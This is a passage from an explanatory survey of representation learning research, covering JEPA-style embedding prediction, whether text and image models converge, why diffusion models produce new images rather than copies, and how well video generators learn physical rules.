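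Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute LeJEPA's target, a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. In such a Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. They argue that the prediction term makes length and direction dependent, so it conflicts with the term that pushes embeddings toward the Gaussian. They also report that LeJEPA's features don't have equal spread. Their alternative, PolarReg, controls lengths and directions separately. On ImageNet it matched LeJEPA's accuracy with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

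Training with SIGReg can still end in the constant solution, even though SIGReg penalizes that solution and the LeJEPA paper says that its method eliminates collapse by construction. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), 3 of 36 text encoders trained with the default strength of SIGReg collapsed abruptly, as did runs at every other strength tried. Limiting the size of each gradient prevented most of these failures.

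### Results for images, video and text

For images, LeJEPA's largest reported test froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its features, reaching 79% accuracy on ImageNet. DINOv2, an earlier joint-embedding model, had reached 86.5% on the same kind of test, after training on a much larger collection of pictures and with the more complicated anti-collapse methods that LeJEPA tries to replace. LeJEPA is simpler, with one setting to tune, and it worked reliably on more than 60 network designs. When trained directly on pictures of galaxies, it also did better than DINOv2 and its successor, which had learned from ordinary photographs.

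V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video. With its encoder frozen and a small classifier on top, it recognised 77.3% of actions in Something-Something v2, a test that depends heavily on motion. It scored 39.7 on a test of predicting what someone in a kitchen will do next, a 44% relative improvement on the previous best model. In that test, a prediction is correct if the right action is among five guesses.

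Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how an action would change the scene's embedding. Given a picture of the goal, the system searches for actions whose predicted embedding is close to the picture's embedding. It could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. This is good evidence that embeddings learned mostly from video contain enough information for some kinds of action.

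Most of these results compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of predicting embeddings. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. Its model looks at pictures or video and predicts the embedding of a written answer. If the question is what happens when someone flips a light switch down, "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both correct but share no words. A word predictor has to learn the probability of each wording, while VL-JEPA can give both answers nearly the same embedding. VL-JEPA did better at captioning and classification than a word predictor with the same vision encoder and training data, with about half as many trainable weights.

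VL-JEPA's wider results were mixed. Without training on the specific tests, it averaged 52.5% on eight video classification tests, while the best rival model averaged 44.7%. But on Kinetics, one of the eight, VL-JEPA scored 64.8% and the rival model scored 76.4%.

The light-switch example suggests that text contains irrelevant detail too. In *LLM-JEPA*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) add embedding prediction to the training of ordinary language models. For example, the model predicts the embedding of a database query from the embedding of the question it answers. They report that this beat standard training by a significant margin on four datasets, including mathematics problems and database queries, with models from four families. If so, predicting words alone isn't the best way to train on text, even though the vocabulary is finite.

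### Text as a record of thought

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a different explanation for the success of language models. They may copy the results of human learning without learning as people do, so their humanlike abilities would not show that people learn by a similarly simple method. He describes training on text as "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains".

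Someone who writes "the cat knocked the vase over" has already separated the scene into objects and identified a cause. A video of the same event has millions of pixels and no labels, so a model has to discover cats, vases and causes for itself. On this view, video models haven't matched language models because they have to do the learning that people did before writing anything down.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) similarly argues that language models imitate the human model of the world rather than the world itself. It cites an estimate that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but express only about 10 bits per second in their behaviour. Text would therefore be the result of enormous selection.

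This also weakens LeCun's comparison between language models and children. In his 2024 slides, he estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much as a language model is trained on. In the later debate, he put both at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. Either way, if text is the product of thought, a byte of it may teach a model much more than a byte of video.

If the main obstacle is continuous data, turning video into discrete tokens, as Toto does, should largely remove it. If the obstacle is wasted capacity, JEPA should remove it. If Levine is right, neither will be enough, because the tokens and embeddings still contain no record of anyone's reasoning. V-JEPA 2 answered questions about videos only after researchers connected it to a language model, which fits Levine's view, though a video encoder has no other way to produce words.

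Some evidence points the other way. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) claims that the best video generators can reason through hard visual puzzles. But these generators usually take written instructions, so their training involves human language, and the internet has plenty of videos of people solving puzzles. The physicist Adam Brown, LeCun's opponent in the debate, pointed out that language models solve olympiad mathematics problems that weren't in their training data. So they do more than repeat text, but someone who copies a method of reasoning can also use it on new problems.

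### Do text and image models converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the representations of language models and of models trained on images alone become more alike as the models get larger. There would be no obvious reason for this if language models only copied human minds. The paper proposed that both are converging on the same statistical model of reality. Quanta Magazine reports that this idea set off a lively debate and many follow-up studies.

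Their measure uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the ten other pictures whose embeddings are closest in the image model. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then count how many neighbours the two lists have in common. Unrelated models would share about 1%. Balestriero and LeCun report that Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, shares 15.4% with DINOv2, which is far above chance but still leaves more than eight neighbours in ten different.

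The same 2026 paper derives conditions under which the agreement should be exact. It starts with a world that can be in any of a finite number of states z. Photographs and captions are different ways of rendering each state, written g₁(z) and g₂(z). Training gives each encoder pairs of observations that belong together, and both encoders get pairs from the same states. The loss depends only on the embeddings. For either encoder f, we can therefore write it in terms of the states:

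loss of f on renderings = loss of h on states, where h(z) = f(g(z))

The right-hand side is the same problem for pictures and for captions. If that problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations, both encoders find it. The distances between embeddings then match exactly, so the nearest neighbours match too.

The theorem assumes that every observation determines the whole state, which no real caption does. It also assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the lowest possible loss. It does not cover JEPAs with a learned predictor, such as V-JEPA 2.

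In practice, the pairs matter most. Two captions of one photograph, written by different people, share the scene but not the wording. Two damaged copies of one caption share both, so an encoder can match them by recording the wording, which has no equivalent in a picture. The paper shows that next-word prediction can be written in a similar form:

loss = −h·w_y + log Σ_v exp(h·w_v)

Here h is the embedding of the text so far, w_y is the vector for the next word, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The first term pulls the text and the next word together, and the second prevents collapse. The text and the next word come from the same document, so they share its author's style as well as its subject. The paper therefore predicts that language models will agree less with image models, although its theorems don't strictly cover language models.

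The researchers tested this by training the same small network in three ways on descriptions of web pictures. The table shows how many nearest neighbours each version then shared with DINOv2.

| What training paired | Texts of 2 million pictures | Texts of 50 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Two descriptions of one picture | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| A text and its next word | 7.1% | 7.9% |
| Two damaged copies of one description | 5.3% | 6.3% |

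A larger network with 109 million weights, trained on paired descriptions of 940 million pictures, reached 18.4%, more than Qwen2.5-72B. On the same texts, next-word prediction needed 42 times as many samples to reach a given level of agreement. But an AI model that had looked at the pictures wrote two of the three descriptions of each one, so the network indirectly received information from images even though it was trained only on text. Agreement with an image model is also a narrow measure, and the network can't write a sentence or solve a problem.

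Convergence doesn't rule out Levine's explanation, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so both kinds of model learn from a human selection of the world. The theorem depends on training with pairs of different observations of the same scene, not on whether the observations are discrete or continuous. This is a further reason to doubt that the difference between discrete and continuous data is decisive. Neighbouring video frames provide such pairs, but the benefit so far is small. When Balestriero and LeCun trained an image encoder on pairs of frames instead of two crops of one frame, its agreement with a text encoder trained on damaged copies of captions rose only from 3.9% to 4.3%.

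## Image generators and the copying of training data

Most image and video generators use diffusion models. These models predict pixels, which LeCun considers wasteful, and train with squared error, which favours blurred averages. Their pictures are still usually sharp because the models remove noise in many small steps. Most of the pictures are also new, which is harder to explain, because a diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss could only copy its training pictures.

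### Removing noise step by step

For each training example, a program adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to every pixel of a picture x, producing a noisy picture y. The network receives y and outputs an estimate f(y) of the clean picture. The loss is the squared difference between f(y) and x. The strength of the noise varies between examples, from barely visible to strong enough to hide the picture completely.

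To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network guesses the clean picture, the program moves part of the way towards that guess, and the network guesses again from the slightly less noisy result. In one common version, lowering the noise from σ to σ′ changes y to

y′ = f(y) + (σ′/σ) × (y − f(y))

A very noisy picture could have come from many clean ones, so the model's first guess is a blurred average of them. Each denoising step makes some of the clean pictures less likely, so the guesses get sharper.

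Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, give the equation behind this method. For the best possible denoiser,

(f(y) − y) / σ² = ∇ log p_σ(y)

where p_σ is the distribution of noisy pictures. A step towards the guess is therefore a step towards more probable pictures. They also show that the KL divergence from the true distribution of pictures to the generator's is limited by how far the network's denoising error exceeds the lowest possible error, added up over all noise levels. Learning to remove noise is thus another way to fit a probability distribution, as cross-entropy is for words.

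### The denoiser with the lowest loss

Suppose the training set contains the pictures x₁ to xₙ, and let wᵢ be the probability that a particular noisy picture y came from xᵢ. Squared error is lowest at the mean, so the best guess is a weighted average of the training pictures:

f(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

If all of them are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the weights:

wᵢ = exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|y − xⱼ|² / 2σ²)

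This is the softmax function from the first section, with higher scores for closer pictures.

If each picture is a single number and the training set is 0 and 1, the calculation can be done by hand. For a noisy value of 0.4 and noise of 0.2, the exponentials for 0 and 1 are e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁻⁴·⁵ = 0.011. The weight on 1 is 0.011 / 0.146, so the best guess is about 0.08, which is close to the training point 0. Halving the noise moves the value from 0.4 to 0.24. The weight on 1 is then about four trillionths, so the next guess is practically 0, and further halvings take the value to 0.12, 0.06 and on towards 0. Starting from 0.6 leads to 1 in the same way.

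*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as positive feedback. As a sample gets closer to one training picture, that picture's weight grows and it pulls the sample in more strongly. With real pictures too, sampling with the exact minimiser ends at a training picture.

Copying has the lowest training loss even when it is wrong. Suppose 0 and 1 were random draws from a source that produces every number between 0 and 1 equally often. The table compares the copier's guess for the noisy value 0.4 with the best guess for that source.

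| Guess | Expected squared error on the training points | Expected squared error on new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (copier) | 0.070 | 0.147 |
| 0.41 (best for the source) | 0.182 | 0.035 |

The ranking reverses, as it did for the table of string frequencies in an earlier section. The number of pictures needed to stop the exact minimiser from copying grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so collecting enough of them is impractical. A generator that makes new pictures has therefore not minimised its loss, and something else in its design or training must explain why it doesn't copy.

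### Two networks that draw the same faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed duplicates from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and trained pairs of networks on separate sets of its faces. The networks were U-Nets, a convolutional design that applies small filters across the picture. The researchers then started both networks in each pair from the same random noise and compared the results.

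Two networks trained on different sets of face photographs copied faces from their own sets when each set had up to 100 pictures. With 1,000 pictures each, they produced distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, they produced faces that were nearly identical to each other's and didn't resemble pictures in either training set. Networks that had only stored their training photographs could not have agreed in this way. The agreement shows that the networks' output no longer depended on which faces they had trained on, but not that they had learned the correct distribution, since both could share the same error.

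The researchers traced part of the agreement to a shared inductive bias. Near any given noisy picture, such a network acts like

f(y) = Σ λₖ (y·eₖ) eₖ

where each eₖ is a pattern of light and dark. Patterns with λₖ near 1 pass through and those with λₖ near 0 disappear. In the trained networks, the surviving patterns were waves that followed outlines and filled smooth areas, which suit photographs well. When the researchers trained networks on artificial pictures that called for different patterns, the networks kept some of the waves anyway and removed noise less well than they could have. The preference therefore comes partly from the network.

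*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of this preference for waves in convolutional networks, but not in transformer-based diffusion models. The video generator Sora uses a transformer, so the preference can't be the general reason why generators make new pictures.

### Patches instead of whole pictures

Kamb and Ganguli show that novelty follows from two simpler properties of convolutional networks, locality and translation symmetry. Locality means that the network computes each pixel of its guess from a limited window around that pixel. Translation symmetry means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network uses the same filters at every position.

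They found that the denoiser with the lowest loss under these two restrictions is again a weighted average, but of patches. For each pixel, the formula compares the surrounding window with every patch of that size in every training picture, then averages the patches' central pixels, giving closer matches more weight. Windows far apart can match patches from different pictures, so the result is a mosaic.

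The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A denoiser that compares whole pictures can generate only those two. With 3 × 3 windows, the local formula can generate any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own window. Stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. If a picture is 32 pixels wide and its edges wrap around, colouring each of its 16 two-pixel columns black or white alone gives 65,536 possible pictures.

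The formula needs no training, although Kamb and Ganguli set its window size at each stage by measuring trained networks. They gave the formula and the networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting images in pairs. Across two convolutional designs and four datasets of small images, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula matched one U-Net trained on faces better when it did not assume translation symmetry, perhaps because eyes and mouths appear in much the same place in every CelebA photograph.

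The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, including trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture develop separately and nothing constrains the number of legs.

Many generators also contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. For one such network, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies whole pictures. The network's objects were often more coherent than those in the theory's predicted mosaics. The theory therefore explains small convolutional generators very well but only partly explains those with attention.

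A generator that assembles images as a mosaic of training patches is still using a lookup table, with patches as entries instead of whole pictures. It can produce a vast number of new images without any rule for how many legs a pair of trousers has, so a new image is weak evidence that a generator has learned a general solution.

### Stopping before copying begins

Locality can't be the whole explanation, because a U-Net's window can be large enough to cover the entire picture. Such a network can represent the copier, as the U-Nets trained on up to 100 faces showed. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) reports that training normally ends before the network reaches the copier, even though the network can represent it.

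In one experiment, researchers trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale CelebA images and generated samples at intervals during training. They counted a sample as copied if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With a network of 4 million weights, good images appeared after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the size of the training set. Copying began later with larger training sets, after about 300 steps per training image.

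| Training pictures | Steps before pictures are good | Steps before copying begins, by this rule |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |

A network trained on 128 pictures began copying them before its output was good. When trained on 32,768, the network made good new pictures for a long period before copying began. Making the network wider shortened the time to good output and the time to copying in the same proportion.

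Repetition alone does not explain why copying begins later with larger training sets. For the larger sets, each step used 512 pictures, and copying began after the network had seen each picture about 150,000 times, regardless of the size of the set. But the researchers also trained networks on the whole set at every step, so that after a given number of steps all the networks had seen each picture equally often. Copying still began later with larger sets.

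The researchers attribute the delay to the shape of the copier's function. Its broad features are close to those of the true denoiser, and gradient descent learns them early. Its fine detail, which pulls each sample towards one particular training picture, takes much longer to learn. The autoencoders in the previous section similarly learned ear shape long after brightness. In a simplified network whose first layer stays fixed, the researchers could calculate both learning times, and the time for the fine detail again grew in proportion to the number of training pictures.

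If the training set is large enough for a given network, the network can't express the copier, so longer training does no harm. Below that size, stopping early helps, as it did for the networks that counted a's and b's. The experiments covered networks with 1 to 16 million weights. Most practical generators use a different version of gradient descent, which gave the same two stages in far fewer steps on artificial data. The protection against copying isn't complete, since Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training pictures.

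### Moving balls outside the training range

Physics tests whether a model has learned a rule more clearly than faces do, because a physical law determines the right answer even for cases missing from the training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion transformers from random weights on simulated videos of simple shapes. In one task a ball rolled at constant speed, in another two balls collided, and in a third a ball fell along a curve. The model received the first three frames, which were enough to determine the speeds, and generated the rest.

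For the rolling ball, the largest model in the main comparison had 310 million weights and trained on 3 million videos. Its average error in speed was 0.012 on new videos from the training range, barely more than the measurement error of 0.010. When the ball's speed or size was outside that range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models didn't reliably reduce this error. For a medium-sized model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

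Leaving a gap inside the range gave a similar result. A model trained only on very slow and very fast balls tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball to match one of the two groups. When the gap was smaller, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. For collisions, errors were small for missing combinations of speeds inside the convex hull of the training data and large outside it. These results support Chollet's description of local generalisation better than the image tests did.

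Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example. In one experiment, they trained a model on videos of fast balls and then gave it slow ones. When the training videos included mirror images, so that fast balls rolled both ways, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction in the generated videos. In another experiment, every ball in training was red and every square was blue. The model then turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. Similar tests of pairs of properties showed that the model was most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, speed and then shape.

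The training videos in the red and blue experiment fit two rules equally well, "objects keep their shape" and "red things are balls", so the result shows the model's inductive bias rather than a failure to fit the data. A person would choose the first rule, but people have seen many objects besides those in the videos.

The models did much better with new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations, and kept ten of these for testing. People judged 67% of the test videos physically wrong for a model trained on six combinations, but only 10% for a model trained on 60. The second model also trained on ten times as many videos, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the variety of combinations caused the improvement.

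### Between copying the nearest case and learning the rule

In a later experiment on still images, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models from scratch to draw simple shapes from numerical instructions. Models that saw many combinations of properties with few examples of each did better on new combinations than models that saw few combinations with many examples of each. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) describes a very simple case, in which a model drew circles of two sizes and two colours on two backgrounds. It trained on four of the eight combinations and drew the other four correctly.

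Drawing sizes outside the training range was again harder. Sethi and colleagues trained a model to draw circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. It drew 96.8% of intermediate sizes correctly but only 51.5% of sizes outside the range, and it failed in every run from 27 pixels upwards. Training on up to eight times as many images made no clear difference. Even so, its circles outside the range were closer to the requested size than the nearest training size was, at every radius except 1. Copying the nearest training size would not produce this result, so the model had learned something about size that extended a few pixels beyond its training data.

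Both the random seed and the model's design affected how far it extended the pattern beyond its training data. Ten models that differed only in their random seed learned to rotate an arrow, with a quarter of the circle missing from training. Four had an average error below 2 degrees at every missing angle, while three were wrong by more than 30 degrees near the middle of the gap. For circle size, success outside the training range fell from 51.5% to under 10% when the researchers input the number using either of two standard position codes instead of a simple multiplication. It also fell to 7.1% when the model worked on a compressed version of the picture, though dividing that version into more, smaller pieces reversed much of the drop. Kang and colleagues used compressed video, so their design might explain some of the failure they found.

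### General-purpose video generators

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, are much more optimistic. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction for each of 62 kinds of task, with no extra training, and they themselves judged the videos. In some of its 12 attempts at each task, Veo 3 produced plausible floating objects, burning materials, reflections, and falls slowed by air resistance. The researchers also measured its performance on seven other tasks, including mazes of 5 × 5 squares. Veo 3 found a legal route within ten attempts in 78% of these mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released months earlier.

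None of the seven measured tasks was about physics. Google doesn't publish Veo's training videos, so outsiders can't tell whether a floating object resembles anything in them. A language model also rewrites the instructions before Veo receives them, and the researchers suspect that this model solved the Sudokus. They checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture. The results show a broad range of abilities that improved quickly, and they don't contradict Kang and colleagues, who tested inputs that they knew to be outside the training range.

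*ViDecide* (2026) tests video models on puzzles larger than any they trained on. The models trained on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes into place, with up to three boxes, and on FlowFree, a game of connecting matching dots, on boards up to 8 × 8. The tests used four or five boxes and 9 × 9 boards. Models that generated the whole video at once solved almost none of the test puzzles. Models that generated the video frame by frame solved 32–51%, and an additional training method raised this to 38–74%. Each new frame could build on the earlier ones, as each line of a chain of thought does. Some of the FlowFree solutions were longer than any training video, and the model still stopped when the board was complete.

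To test how well video generators predict real physics, researchers often use Physics-IQ, a set of 66 filmed experiments. A generator continues each film for five seconds, and a program compares where, when and how strongly things move with what really happened. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the set's 198 test videos and found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 and irrelevant movements in 59. Correcting these problems and the scoring changed the ranking of six generators as much as if about 4 of the 15 possible pairs had swapped places. Small differences on the original test are therefore weak evidence of which generator has learned more physics.

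### A shaken pendulum

A score for a whole video can also hide whether a model follows a physical law. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six general-purpose video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of an object hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training loss was closely related to the usual diffusion loss and had no term for physics. Each model received a first frame and a record of how the ceiling moved, and had to generate 12 seconds of the object swinging.

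The researchers looked for three effects, each harder to detect than the one before:

- The object should swing most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm.
- It should rise at both ends of its swing, because a rigid rod keeps it on a circle.
- Large swings should take slightly longer than small ones.

For a swing of angle θ (in radians), the time is approximately

T(θ) = T₀ × (1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is the time for a very small swing. A swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees. This effect hardly shows in the training videos, where it accounts for 0.74% of the squared movement.

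All six models reproduced the first effect, and five reproduced all three. The best model, Wan, had an average error of less than one pixel across 400 new cases, which included new earthquakes, new kinds of object, and lengths slightly outside the training range. When the shaking was halved, changed or stopped midway, Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 tests. A model that replayed the closest training video would fail this test, because no training record contained such a change.

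Five models could also continue a free swing from 60 degrees, with no earthquake, after seeing two seconds of it. But when they saw only a single frame, most left the object hanging in mid-air, and only Wan made it swing, in three of four runs. One frame shows the angle but not the speed, so Li and colleagues distinguish between failing to learn the law and failing to work out the state it applies to. Someone who tested only single frames would have concluded that four of the models had not learned the law.

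The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but don't enforce physical laws. The pendulum models don't enforce them either, but they reproduced a regularity precise enough to predict a small change in timing. They had advantages that the models of Kang and colleagues lacked, including earlier training on ordinary video, and their tests stayed closer to the training data. None of the six could produce a normal swing before fine-tuning, although at that point most could not use the information about the shaking.

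*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) also reports evidence from inside other video generators. Researchers could tell from a model's internal numbers whether a real video was physically plausible, even when the model's own videos broke the same physical laws. The model may not use this information when it generates motion, so a video of a ball floating upwards is poor evidence that it learned nothing about gravity.
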